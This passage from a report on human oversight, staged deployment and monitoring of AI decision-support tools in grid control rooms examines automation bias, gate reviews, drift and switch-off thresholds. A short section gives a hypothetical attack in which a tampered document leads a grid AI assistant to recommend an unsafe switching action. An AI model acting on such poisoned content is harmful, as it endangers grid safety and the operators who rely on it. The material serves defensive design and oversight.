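TenneT therefore gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans. The first four steps run separately, on a large set of historical days. Each evening, only the last step runs, checking the listed plans against the new forecast and displaying the results. The developers revise the list less often, for example monthly, after reviewing new plans with the operators.

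Keeping a fixed list of plans and reviewing it monthly saves operators a great deal of reading. If the tool produced 25 new plans a night, an operator would need 125 hours a month to study all 750 at ten minutes each. Studying five replacements on a fixed list takes 50 minutes. Operators can also learn from experience how a plan behaves. The monthly review is a small approval step for each plan, and it lets operators object on a quiet afternoon instead of during a busy evening.

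In return, TenneT gave up plans tailored to the day. The shortlist is likely to be weakest on days unlike any in the historical set, such as the first sunny Sunday after a large solar park opens. A plan may also stop working between reviews if the network changes, although the nightly check should reveal this.

Later research suggests that the loss on ordinary days is small. In simulations from *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026), adding one well-chosen alternative configuration cut generation costs by 0.046–0.135% in most cases. Searching for the best configuration at every time step took more than two days to compute per case and lowered total costs only slightly further.

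Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, found something similar on a test network modelled on Germany's. Their optimiser proposed 76 switching actions in 12 hours, which they did not expect operators to accept. For most of that period it alternated between two configurations, and keeping either one throughout worsened the result by at most 0.5%. Both studies measure cost in simulation, and neither tests a shortlist on the rare days when it would matter most.

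### GridOptions since 2024

GridOptions is still in use, but public accounts don't show that it has moved to a later stage. In April 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* described it as a standalone tool with a simple interface, which TenneT still needed to connect to other control-room software and extend to other time horizons.

One reason to extend it is that a plan chosen the evening before cannot allow for events the forecasts miss. For his thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched TenneT's operators during two half-shifts. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours, and one overload appeared that none had predicted. The senior operator isolated part of the grid as a quick fix, which temporarily put the grid at greater risk, then searched several separate systems for the cause.

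*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a different way of working for each of three time horizons. A day ahead, the operator would look for plans that hold up under several weather forecasts. During the day, the operator would prepare a series of plans to adopt as conditions tightened. In an emergency, the operator would name the region and ask for a plan within five minutes. These are designs, and according to the paper, the deployed tool still gives one-way advice.

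Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* reports that between October 2025 and March 2026 TenneT built ReFlow, a platform that runs many grid calculations in parallel and is at least ten times faster than the previous system. If GridOptions became ten times faster, a calculation that now takes an hour would take six minutes, but LF Energy does not report that GridOptions and ReFlow are connected. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* aims for less than 15 minutes from start to finish on much larger networks.

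Faster computers solve only part of the problem that led to the shortlist, because operators would still need time to understand new plans. On difficult days, TenneT could add one or two plans to the familiar list and mark them as new.

### Swissgrid: from unused advice to automatic action

The Swiss grid company Swissgrid has a tool called Optimizer Autopilot for correcting mismatches between generation and consumption. It does this with control energy, which is reserve power that Swissgrid buys from power stations and other suppliers. Some of this reserve responds automatically, and some has to be requested. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the company prefers to use the requested reserve first and keep the automatic reserve for critical situations. The tool forecasts the imbalance and picks the cheapest suitable offer.

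The project began with several master's theses. Swissgrid's own account, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* (Steiner, 2026), reports that operators were sceptical of the first prototype and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, which increased usage. The teams then decided to "simply give it a try" and made the advisory tool automatic. The automatic version went into live operation between January and May 2025.

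Swissgrid's experience is a fair objection to the idea that a tool must always work well as an adviser before it is automated. If a decision recurs all day and takes a minute to review, reviewing the advice may take operators more time than it saves. Activating reserves also suits automation better than switching does, because the company soon sees the effect on the balance and can activate more or less a few minutes later.

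Evidence also accumulates faster. A tool that makes one decision every quarter of an hour makes 35,040 a year. A year without a serious error would put the bound at about 1 in 11,700, compared with the earlier bound of 0.8%, or about 1 in 120, for a year of daily plans. The quarter-hourly decisions are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but still large.

Steiner describes the Swissgrid teams' common goal as the highest possible usage rate. That is a poor requirement for moving to the next stage, because operators can use a bad tool constantly. Interns were also helping the operators, so the rate did not measure how much they would use the tool on a normal shift without that help. Swissgrid has not published the error rates it required or the conditions for returning to manual activation.

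Even how much authority the tool has is hard to establish. Steiner writes that it activates control energy fully automatically while operators keep an overview. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* says it makes recommendations. Both descriptions may be true, for different months or different reserves, but a gate document would have to specify which one applies.

The results look good, although the tool accounts for only part of them. In January Swissgrid (2026) reported 22% fewer activations of automatic reserve in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier, partly because of the tool. Solar forecasts had also improved. In April Swissgrid (2026) reported that procurement costs had fallen from 684.5 to 462.6 million francs, and credited both the tool and better purchasing. Swissinfo puts the saving from the tool at €20 million, which would be less than a tenth of that fall.

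### How staging fails

A pilot can go on for years because nobody has to end it. Extending it lets the sponsor avoid admitting failure and the control room avoid taking responsibility for a new system. Most of the topology tools in NESO's review were in roughly this position, live in some form but dependent on support staff to run them. During a long pilot, operators have to keep up two ways of working, and they may come to rely on a tool that has no permanent budget and nobody on call at night.

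The simplest remedy is an expiry date, when the signatories must move the tool to the next stage, send it back or shut it down. If they do nothing, it switches off. NESO's plan does set dates for its releases, with a first usable version for Britain by March 2028, further releases after that, and a complete system in everyday use by April 2036. Ten years is long enough for the people who set the requirements to have left, so each release needs its own approval decision.

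Trials can also be too easy, because developers sit beside the operators, volunteers go first, and the weather may be mild. A 180-day trial has about a 41% chance (0.995¹⁸⁰) of missing a condition that arises on one day in 200. According to Swissgrid's annual report, grid operations in general ran more smoothly in 2025, the year the tool went live, than in 2024. When Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues evaluated GridOptions in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), they included no situations in which GridOptions gave poor advice.

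The gate for moving to the next stage should require a minimum number of difficult cases as well as a minimum number of days. A grid operator could require 40 congested days, ten of them with a major line out for maintenance, however long that takes. If too few of these days occur, the operator can fill the gap with simulations, provided the gate document states which results came from the simulator.

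The third failure, untested expansion, is harder to notice because each step looks small. Someone adds four substations, a software update changes the search, or staff in a regional control room ask for a login. Swissgrid plans to expand its tool into a "modular product family" as a basis for further automation. GridOptions' developers list more substations, line switching, changes in generation and use closer to real time as possible extensions. These may all be good ideas, but the evidence from the first release does not cover them.

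Gardner and colleagues list constraints that optimisers cannot easily include, such as short-circuit currents, the order of switching, the availability of field staff and plans for restoring power after a blackout. Operators who have worked in one area for years know many of these by heart and will reject a plan that ignores them. When a switching tool moves to a new area, its users may lack that knowledge and accept such a plan.

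To prevent this, the gate document should state what the signatories approved: the substations, permitted actions, users, time horizon, data sources and software version. Any change then requires a new gate review, but only of the evidence it affects. A new screen layout needs a short test with operators. Using GridOptions in real time instead of the evening before would need much more testing, because operators who now have an evening to examine a plan might have only a few minutes.

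## Keeping the operator's review effective

An operator who has only a few minutes may approve a plan without examining it closely, and the log will still record an approval. To catch bad advice, the operator needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the tool, the competence to judge the advice, the authority to refuse it, and assurance that the company won't punish a reasonable refusal. The EU's AI Act requires competent oversight of high-risk tools, but a control room with an approval button can still lack any of these five things.

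### Approval without review

The time available depends on the action as well as the emergency. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action takes. The time left for review is therefore

deadline − time the action takes − time when the advice appears.

Suppose a line will overload at 18:00 and the tool proposes a remedy at 17:15. If the remedy is a remote switching operation that takes five minutes, the operator has 40 minutes to examine it. If a crew needs 40 minutes to reach a substation, the operator has only five, though the approval button looks the same in both cases. Cutting staff can also reduce the time operators have for review. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* gives a hypothetical example of this in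 a nuclear control room where an AI warning system now ranks and filters the alarms.

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 shows why operators need independent information. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but for more than two hours the operators took the unlit light to mean it was shut. An AI tool's explanation can mislead operators in the same way if it draws on the same data as the recommendation. In the hypothetical blackout, telephoning the substation would have been a better check than looking at the screen again.

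A certified operator can know the grid well and still not know where the tool tends to fail. Fallon describes training in which operators study some of a tool's training data, then sort and annotate cases it classified correctly and incorrectly. This teaches them more about when to doubt the tool than a lesson on how to open the program and read its colours.

Operators can have formal authority to refuse a plan the AI recommends but little practical ability to do so. If accepting a plan takes one click and refusing it means waking a manager, most operators will need a very good reason to refuse. They also can't refuse for long if nobody has prepared another plan.

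Penalties and rewards also affect how operators review AI advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which changing the incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance on AI advice. It also warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse, so paying operators a bonus each time they reject AI advice would be a mistake. A company could instead judge each rejection as a regulator judges spending, by whether it was reasonable given what the operator knew at the time.

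### Does approval just move the blame?

In Elish's account, an operator who approves a tool's advice becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures and so protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Yet the tool largely determines what the operator sees and how long they have to decide. After a failure, the log shows who clicked "approve", and the investigation may stop there, leaving the tool, the data and the staffing unchanged.

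After the accident at Three Mile Island, one of Elish's cases, much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the presidential commission also found serious faults in their training, the procedures and the design of the control room. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that an AI system can change what people attend to and how confident they feel, even while they remain formally responsible for the decision.

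The main reply is that somebody still has to decide. Mussi and colleagues note that grid companies designate a lead operator in advance, for example by geographic area, because several control rooms may be dealing with the same problem. If nobody were named, each control room could wait for another to act while a line overheats. People would still look for someone to blame afterwards, but it would be harder to establish who could have acted.

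This is a good argument for giving one person the authority to decide, but a poor one for making that person answer for faults they had no way to see. A company can hold the operator responsible for the decision, an engineer for the grid model, the people who signed off at the gate for releasing the tool, and a manager for staffing. In the hypothetical blackout, the operator would answer for whether they tested the switching plan, which they did. The engineer would answer for the breaker in the wrong position.

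Elish's criticism is hardest to answer when a company can't show that its operators could have caught the error. Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for grid, rail and air traffic companies, call it an open question whether human oversight is feasible.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls these commission and omission errors.

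Few control-room experiments deliberately test either kind. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people, mostly engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. It divided them into four groups of 23 and gave one group an AI decision-support system, so it compared levels of support rather than the effects of good and bad advice. The better evidence on imperfect advice comes from simulated ships and from hospitals.

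Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked people to steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision. A decision aid recommended a turn, and participants had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose one. The aid recommended the wrong direction in four of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it failed. The design builds on an earlier study by Wickens and colleagues, in which a similar aid was right 87% of the time but participants followed it only 71% of the time.

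Participants in that earlier study relied on the aid less than its accuracy warranted. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right, which fitted the usual rule of passing behind the other ship, but only 63% of those to turn left. Rejecting the aid made encounters much less safe, since the ships passed more than twice as far apart when participants took its advice. Trained mariners would presumably do better than these participants, who were students working on a simplified task. But a company can't assume that adding a human check makes a fairly accurate tool safer.

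In the first of Pharmer and colleagues' two experiments, participants followed the aid more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which factors it used. In the second, half the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, but this did not help. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a hospital simulation in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten patients, with different kinds of AI help. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones degraded it by more than 100%. Explanatory notes shown with the predictions pointed to the relevant data but had little influence, even when they didn't support the prediction, because a solid red bar showing the AI's prediction overwhelmed them.

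Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first ten, to establish its credibility, and then wrong on 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

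Other studies found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed it in about 7% of cases, and they performed better overall with AI help. They were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether those suggestions were right or wrong. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors more severe.

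*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly.

No published figure exists for grid operators using a recommendation tool. They are experts with a lot at stake, so their rate may be closer to the pathologists' than the students', but the radiologists were experts too. The pathologists differed in forming an opinion before they saw the AI's, which may matter. A grid company could copy this for next-day planning by asking operators to note which lines worry them before they open the tool, though they would rarely have time in an emergency.

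The effort needed to refuse a plan also affects how well operators review it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. In a control room, refusing a plan usually means finding another, so the next-best plan should be as easy to open as the first.

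### Slower reactions and lost skills

Operators may also be slower to take over when a tool does more of the work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students in an air traffic simulation. For half, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the students to judge the danger. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Each version missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

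Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many of them as the other group did. A 12-second delay matters much less to a grid operator with 15 minutes than to an air traffic controller, so this study is only weak evidence against automating more of a slow task.

Workload had a clearer effect. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. For each point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. Human review is therefore likely to be weakest on hard shifts, when the company may rely on it most.

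Griffiths and colleagues measured reactions over a few hours, not the loss of skill over months. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

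No comparable measurement seems to exist for power grids, but operators there might lose practice. If eight operators share 120 congested days a year equally, each plans the switching for 15 days. If they adopt the tool's plan on 80% of those days, each makes only three plans of their own a year. New operators could be affected most, because they may gain less experience if they always start from the tool's answer. In the mammogram experiment, experience gave some protection against wrong advice. Regular drills without the tool can replace some of the lost practice.

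### What the GridOptions user study tested

TenneT's GridOptions tool has the best-documented user study of any AI tool in a grid control room. Viebahn and colleagues tested it in the control room with each of its eight users, all senior operators, one at a time. Each operator attempted 11 small tasks, and the researchers recorded whether they completed each one alone, with help or not at all. The researchers then asked three of the eight to carry out broader tasks freely and to rate the tool's usability and their own workload.

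| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task, and four completed all 11 without help, which is a good result for a new control-room tool. The usability and workload scores are less certain because they came from three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked for their excellent results on the first tasks.

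The study showed that operators can use GridOptions, but it included no faulty advice, so it did not test whether they would notice a bad plan. An operator who accepted every plan unchecked could have scored 100 for task success and reported no workload. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose testing operators with faulty advice as a next step.

The recordings also show that operators found the overloaded hours and lines, then compared alternative plans in the same way. They sometimes skipped the last step, a drawing of which switches to move, because they already knew which ones to move. The researchers described this process in 20 steps, which matched how they had expected people to use the tool. None of the steps involves consulting a source of information outside the tool. Operators may well consult other sources on a real shift, but a test of error detection would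 have to record whether they do.

### One recommendation, several options or a shared plan

The simplest design shows the operator one recommendation to accept or reject. This is quick to read and suits a routine action that another system can check. But the operator has nothing to compare the recommendation with, and has to start again after rejecting it.

GridOptions shows operators several plans with evidence for and against each, such as the lines that would still be heavily loaded. Its developers argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool, because operators use their own expertise to choose. The user study did not test this claim.

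Some evidence comes from outside control rooms. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. This helped people much more when the model's own answer was right than when it was wrong. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong, an increase that was not statistically significant.

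The options in a list can also be less independent than they look. If the grid model records a breaker's position incorrectly, all 25 plans may depend on the same mistake. One option should therefore be to leave the grid alone, and the operator should have a way to check the data behind the list.

In the third design, the operator and the tool refine a plan together. The operator might rule out a substation because no crew is available, information the software lacks, and the tool then searches again. Mussi and colleagues favour this kind of exploration because simple explanations still require operators to trust the tool blindly. But refining a plan together takes longer, and operators may be less critical of a plan they helped to make. A constraint the operator adds can also exclude the best plan without anyone noticing.

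### Real time, the same day and the day ahead

The best design depends partly on how much time the operator has. Koster and colleagues asked TenneT operators to think aloud during two control-room sessions. They found that as an event approaches, its forecast becomes more certain but operators have less time to respond. They therefore propose three ways of working. The last row of the table is an assessment of these proposals, not one of their findings.

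| | Real time | Same day | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Result | One plan to use now | A series of plans to adopt in steps | Groups of plans for different forecasts |
| Operator's part | Set the region and time limit, then choose | Weigh cost against risk and fix parts of the plan | Compare forecasts and decide which ones matter |
| Tool's part | Search quickly within those limits | Search again after each change, then monitor the plan | Test plans made for one forecast against another |
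| Likely weakness in the review | The region is too small | The operator grows attached to the plan | Every forecast misses the same event |

In the real-time example, a component has just failed and the grid has exceeded its safety limits. The operator first looks at the plans already prepared. A quick search follows, which also allows for a second failure, and the tool shows the trade-offs between the results.

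On the same day, the operator has time for several rounds. In the example, one substation configuration appears in most of the good plans, so the operator holds it fixed and asks the tool what to do at a second substation. Some congestion remains, so the operator holds both configurations fixed and searches again. Once the operator has adopted the series of configurations, the tool keeps testing them against new forecasts and warns the operator when they stop working well.

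Committing to a plan the day before may be premature. The operator sees four forecasts that disagree about where congestion will occur, chooses two that differ in important ways, and asks whether the plans for one would also work for the other. The operator may then decide to wait and watch.

This division of work is sensible, but the study did not test it on operators. The real-time version also leaves the least time for review when a mistake could do the most damage. A company could compensate by limiting the tool in an emergency to plans that operators had already reviewed under calmer conditions. This would extend TenneT's fixed shortlist to emergencies, with the same trade-off.

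### When most alarms are false

A tool that only gives warnings has a different problem. Suppose a detector watches for an event that occurs about once in 1,000 hours. It catches 95% of real events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. In 1,000 hours, it produces on average 0.95 real alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95/(0.95 + 9.99) = 8.7%,

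or about 9%. The detector is accurate by most standards, but ten of every 11 alarms are false because the event is so rare.

Even a detector that caught every event would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of hours would raise it to 49%. Requiring confirmation from a second detector would raise it to 47% if that detector confirmed 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. But the pair would miss almost 10% of events instead of 5%, and these figures hold only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated.

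If five operators take turns at a desk staffed around the clock, each hears an alarm about every 19 days and a real one about every seven months. They will learn from experience that the alarm is usually false, as the operator in the Queensland fluoride case had.

Ignoring an alarm with a 9% chance of being real would still be a mistake. In the earlier example of blackout warnings, acting was worthwhile if the chance of a real event was above 1 in 5,000, and 9% is more than 400 times that. The company should therefore make the first response quick, such as a two-minute check of a separate sensor, and keep the full response for alarms that the check supports. Fallon found that operators in training had trouble managing alarms, especially when they rotated between desks. The proposed remedies were consistent terms and a link from each alarm to its help file.

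Silence causes the opposite problem, because operators may come to trust it too much. A quiet hour has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of hiding a real event, so trusting it is nearly always right. But over 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, the detector will miss about one event, and operators who have stopped watching the underlying readings would then have no warning. The marine insurer Gard similarly warns in *AIS-assisted collisions* (2026) that relying too much on ships' identification signals may contribute to some accidents at sea.

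### Testing whether the review works

A company can plant bad advice in simulator sessions to find out whether operators catch it. It should not do this on the live grid, where somebody might act on the advice. The errors should vary in kind and difficulty. One plan could rely on yesterday's outage list, another could cause an overload in a neighbouring area, and in a third case the tool could fail to give a warning. At least one error should appear in both the tool and the simulator's grid model, so that only a telephone call or another measurement would reveal it. The Ohio State researchers likewise recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI.

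The sessions need to include good advice too, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error. A simple score is the share of good advice accepted minus the share of bad advice accepted. An operator who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. One who accepts 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad advice scores 60 points.

A small test gives only a rough idea of how often operators miss bad plans. In the gate example from the previous section, operators rejected 15 of 16 bad plans. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that they would miss fewer than about 26% of similar ones. To show a miss rate below 10% with the same confidence, they would have to catch about 30 in a row. If only one scenario in ten contained an error, so that operators would not come to expect them, the test would take 300 scenarios, or 50 hours at ten minutes each. Eight operators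 could split the work, at a little over six hours each. Planting errors more often would save time but would also make operators unusually alert.

Measuring the state of the simulated grid helps separate good decisions from mere agreement with the tool. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) add up how far each component is outside its limits and count the changes the operator made. They also record completion time and use variation in heart rate as a sign of mental effort. Companies should keep individual scores out of disciplinary decisions, or operators will learn to reject anything doubtful during tests.

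On the live system, the company has to review acceptances as well as refusals. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Suppose a tool makes 40 recommendations a day, two of them bad, and operators refuse one bad recommendation and three good ones. A manager who reviews only the refusals will find that three out of four were mistaken, and may tell operators to trust the tool more. That manager won't see the bad recommendation that operators accepted. If the manager also reviews four randomly chosen acceptances a day, they should include about three bad recommendations a month.

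The records could follow the design of a planned AI assistant for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the system would log their commands and compare them with the AI's advice. A grid company could also record the time between opening a plan and approving it, to detect when operators approve plans without reviewing them, for example when they usually take 15 seconds to approve a plan that takes four minutes to read.

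The simulator results can also replace the guessed value of *m*, the share of errors that checks miss, in the earlier formula for expected loss, *emC*. In the emergency tool example, *m* was one half and the expected loss was €50,000 per use. If operators miss 80% of realistic planted errors, the expected loss is €80,000, and the company should reconsider whether the tool may give that kind of advice.

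## Monitoring the tool and working without it

Simulator tests measure how well operators catch the tool's errors, but the results may no longer apply once a new solar park changes the power flows or the supplier updates the tool. The company therefore has to keep checking the tool after release and maintain a way of running the network without it.

### Keeping enough to reconstruct a decision

After the hypothetical blackout, an engineer would probably correct the breaker's position in the grid model the next morning. If the log held only a link to the model, anyone who reran the optimiser would then get different and perhaps sensible advice, and nobody could show why the operator opened the line. The company has to store a copy of the data as it stood at the time. A full record of that evening could look like this:

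| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input data | Copy of the grid model and measurements at 18:52; breaker B7 shown as closed, position last confirmed nine days earlier |
| Software | Optimiser version 4.2 and its settings |
| Advice | Open line 12; two alternatives ranked lower |
| What the operator saw | Image of the screen at 18:53, with no sign of the breaker reading's age |
| Action | Simulator check at 18:56; supervisor agreed at 18:59; line opened at 19:01 |
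| Reason | "Relieves line 9, no violations in simulator" |

The screen image is easy to leave out, but here it protects the operator. Without it, an investigator might find the age of the breaker reading in the database and conclude that the operator had ignored it.

CISA advises companies to log an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from a person's. With language models, the company also has to store each answer, because the same question may produce a different one later. Storage is cheap. If each record takes 50 megabytes, 40 recommendations a day take up about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping records from high-risk tools, which is short because a regulator may still be investigating years later.

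Utilities need a record of the alerts that an AI filter dismisses. Utility Dive gives the example of a security system that flags 10,000 events a day, of which an AI tool forwards 500. Few utilities could explain why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. Staff could check a random 100 of the dismissed events each day. If they found no mistakes in 30 days, the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to nine or ten wrongly dismissed events a day.

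A simple test of the log is to pick a past decision at random and ask someone who was not on shift to reconstruct it from the entries.

### Drift, frozen data and acceptance rates

Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs as the system or its data become less like the data the model was trained on. A demand forecast can also get worse because the weather was hard to predict. To tell the two apart, the company can run a simpler forecast for the same days. If only the AI forecast gets worse, drift is the likelier explanation. If both get worse, the cause may be the weather or a change that neither model has learned, such as a large new data centre.

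Slow drift is hard to see in daily figures. Suppose the daily error averages 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A common rule in factory quality control raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, here 3.5%. If the average error drifts up to 2.6%, only about one day in 28 exceeds that limit. A seven-day average varies much less, by 0.5/√7 = 0.19 points, so its limit is

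2.0 + 3 × 0.19 = 2.57%,

and more than half of all weeks would exceed it. This assumes that each day's error is independent of the last. Since errors often persist, the company should measure the variation between past weeks instead of calculating it from single days.

Engineers can check a tool that recommends switching by simulating each plan afterwards with measured demand and generation, as they did at the gate. They can also run a fixed set of old cases through the tool every night. If its answers change, something in the software has changed. If they stay the same while new plans get worse, the grid has probably changed.

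Missing data is easy to detect, but a frozen reading is harder to spot because it still looks plausible. The company can check each reading's timestamp and whether a value that normally fluctuates has stayed exactly the same for ten minutes. If the share of missing or frozen inputs exceeds a set limit, the tool should stop giving advice.

The acceptance rate is harder to interpret. With 40 recommendations a day and an acceptance rate of 80%, chance alone moves the monthly figure by about two points either way. A rise to 90% is therefore probably a real change, and it means either that the advice has improved or that operators have stopped checking it. If approval times have halved and the sampled acceptances contain as many bad plans as before, operators are probably checking less. A fall can be an early sign of drift, because operators may notice drift before it shows up in the charts.

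A tool's performance on ordinary days provides little evidence of how it will perform in an emergency. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a disaster that its training data represent poorly. It also describes simulations in which the grid as a whole performed worse as more of its operators used AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those with it. A company that monitored only its own tool could miss this effect, so neighbouring control rooms should tell each other when they adopt an AI tool.

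### What an update does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the version of the tool that was tested. Suppose a tool has produced a year of daily plans without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.8%, and the supplier then changes the search method. The company could repeat the year-long test, but it would never finish if updates arrived every few months.

An easier method is to replay stored cases through both versions. If they give the same advice in 1,000 representative cases, the new version differs in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. Adding this to the old version's upper bound of 0.8% gives the new version a failure rate of at most 1.1%. This total holds with about 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the versions disagree in 40 cases, engineers can study those 40 and decide how much to retest.

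This works only if the company knows the model has been updated. A supplier that hosts the model on its own computers can change it without warning, so the contract should lock the version and require notice of changes. The company should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. It should not refuse all updates, because an old model becomes less accurate as conditions change and may have security flaws.

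### A worked threshold for switching the tool off

CISA tells companies to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, but gives no numbers. Suppose a grid company uses an AI model to forecast demand three hours ahead, every 15 minutes. Demand is about 40,000 megawatts, and the company holds 1,500 megawatts of reserve against forecast errors. Its rule could be:

| Part of the rule | Choice |
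|---|---|
| Error limit | 1,200 megawatts, or 3% of demand, which leaves 300 megawatts of the reserve |
| Duration | Four readings in a row |
| Who switches the tool off | The operator at the demand desk, without asking permission |
| What replaces it | The previous statistical forecast, which still runs in the background |
| Who restores it | The heads of forecasting and of the control room, once engineers have found the cause |

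The duration prevents one faulty meter from triggering the rule. Suppose 1% of readings exceed the limit in normal use. If readings were independent, four in a row would occur by chance about once in 2,900 years. But a bad reading often follows another. If each reading above the limit has a 50% chance of being followed by one more, the number of runs of at least four in a year's 35,040 readings is

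35,040 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5³ ≈ 22.

Here 0.01 × 0.5 is the share of readings that start a run, and 0.5³ is the chance that three more follow. Requiring eight readings would cut unnecessary switches to between one and two a year, but operators would use a bad forecast for another hour before switching. If the old forecast is only slightly worse than the AI one, accepting 22 unnecessary switches a year may be the better choice.

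The rule is also slower than it looks. If the model goes wrong at noon, its first bad forecast is for 15:00, and the fourth bad reading arrives at 15:45. By then operators have planned with bad forecasts for almost four hours and must revise their plans up to 18:45. Comparing the AI forecast with the old one at noon would give an earlier warning, but it wouldn't show which forecast was wrong.

Sometimes both forecasts are wrong, for instance when a storm arrives early. Switching from one to the other doesn't help then, so operators should arrange more reserve and call in a human forecaster.

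### Obvious, silent and plausible failures

A threshold on accuracy catches only errors that somebody can measure in time. If the screen goes blank, operators can turn to the fallback at once, but in a silent failure the tool stops working while the screen looks normal. For example, a detector that no longer receives data gives no warnings, just as it would when nothing is wrong. The company can guard against this by sending a made-up event through a test channel every few minutes and raising a separate alarm if no warning comes out.

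Plausible but wrong advice passes that test because the software is running normally. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. An attacker tampers with a document that a grid company's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that seems to follow procedure. A tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the false information, which delays recovery. The main protection is again independent information.

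### The blackout of August 2003

The best-documented silent failure in a grid control room involved conventional alarm software, not AI. The software failed in Ohio on 14 August 2003, while another organisation's grid analysis was also out of action. The blackout that followed cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some areas had no power for two days.

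According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm, and unprocessed data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and the system automatically moved the stalled software to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Some screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading.

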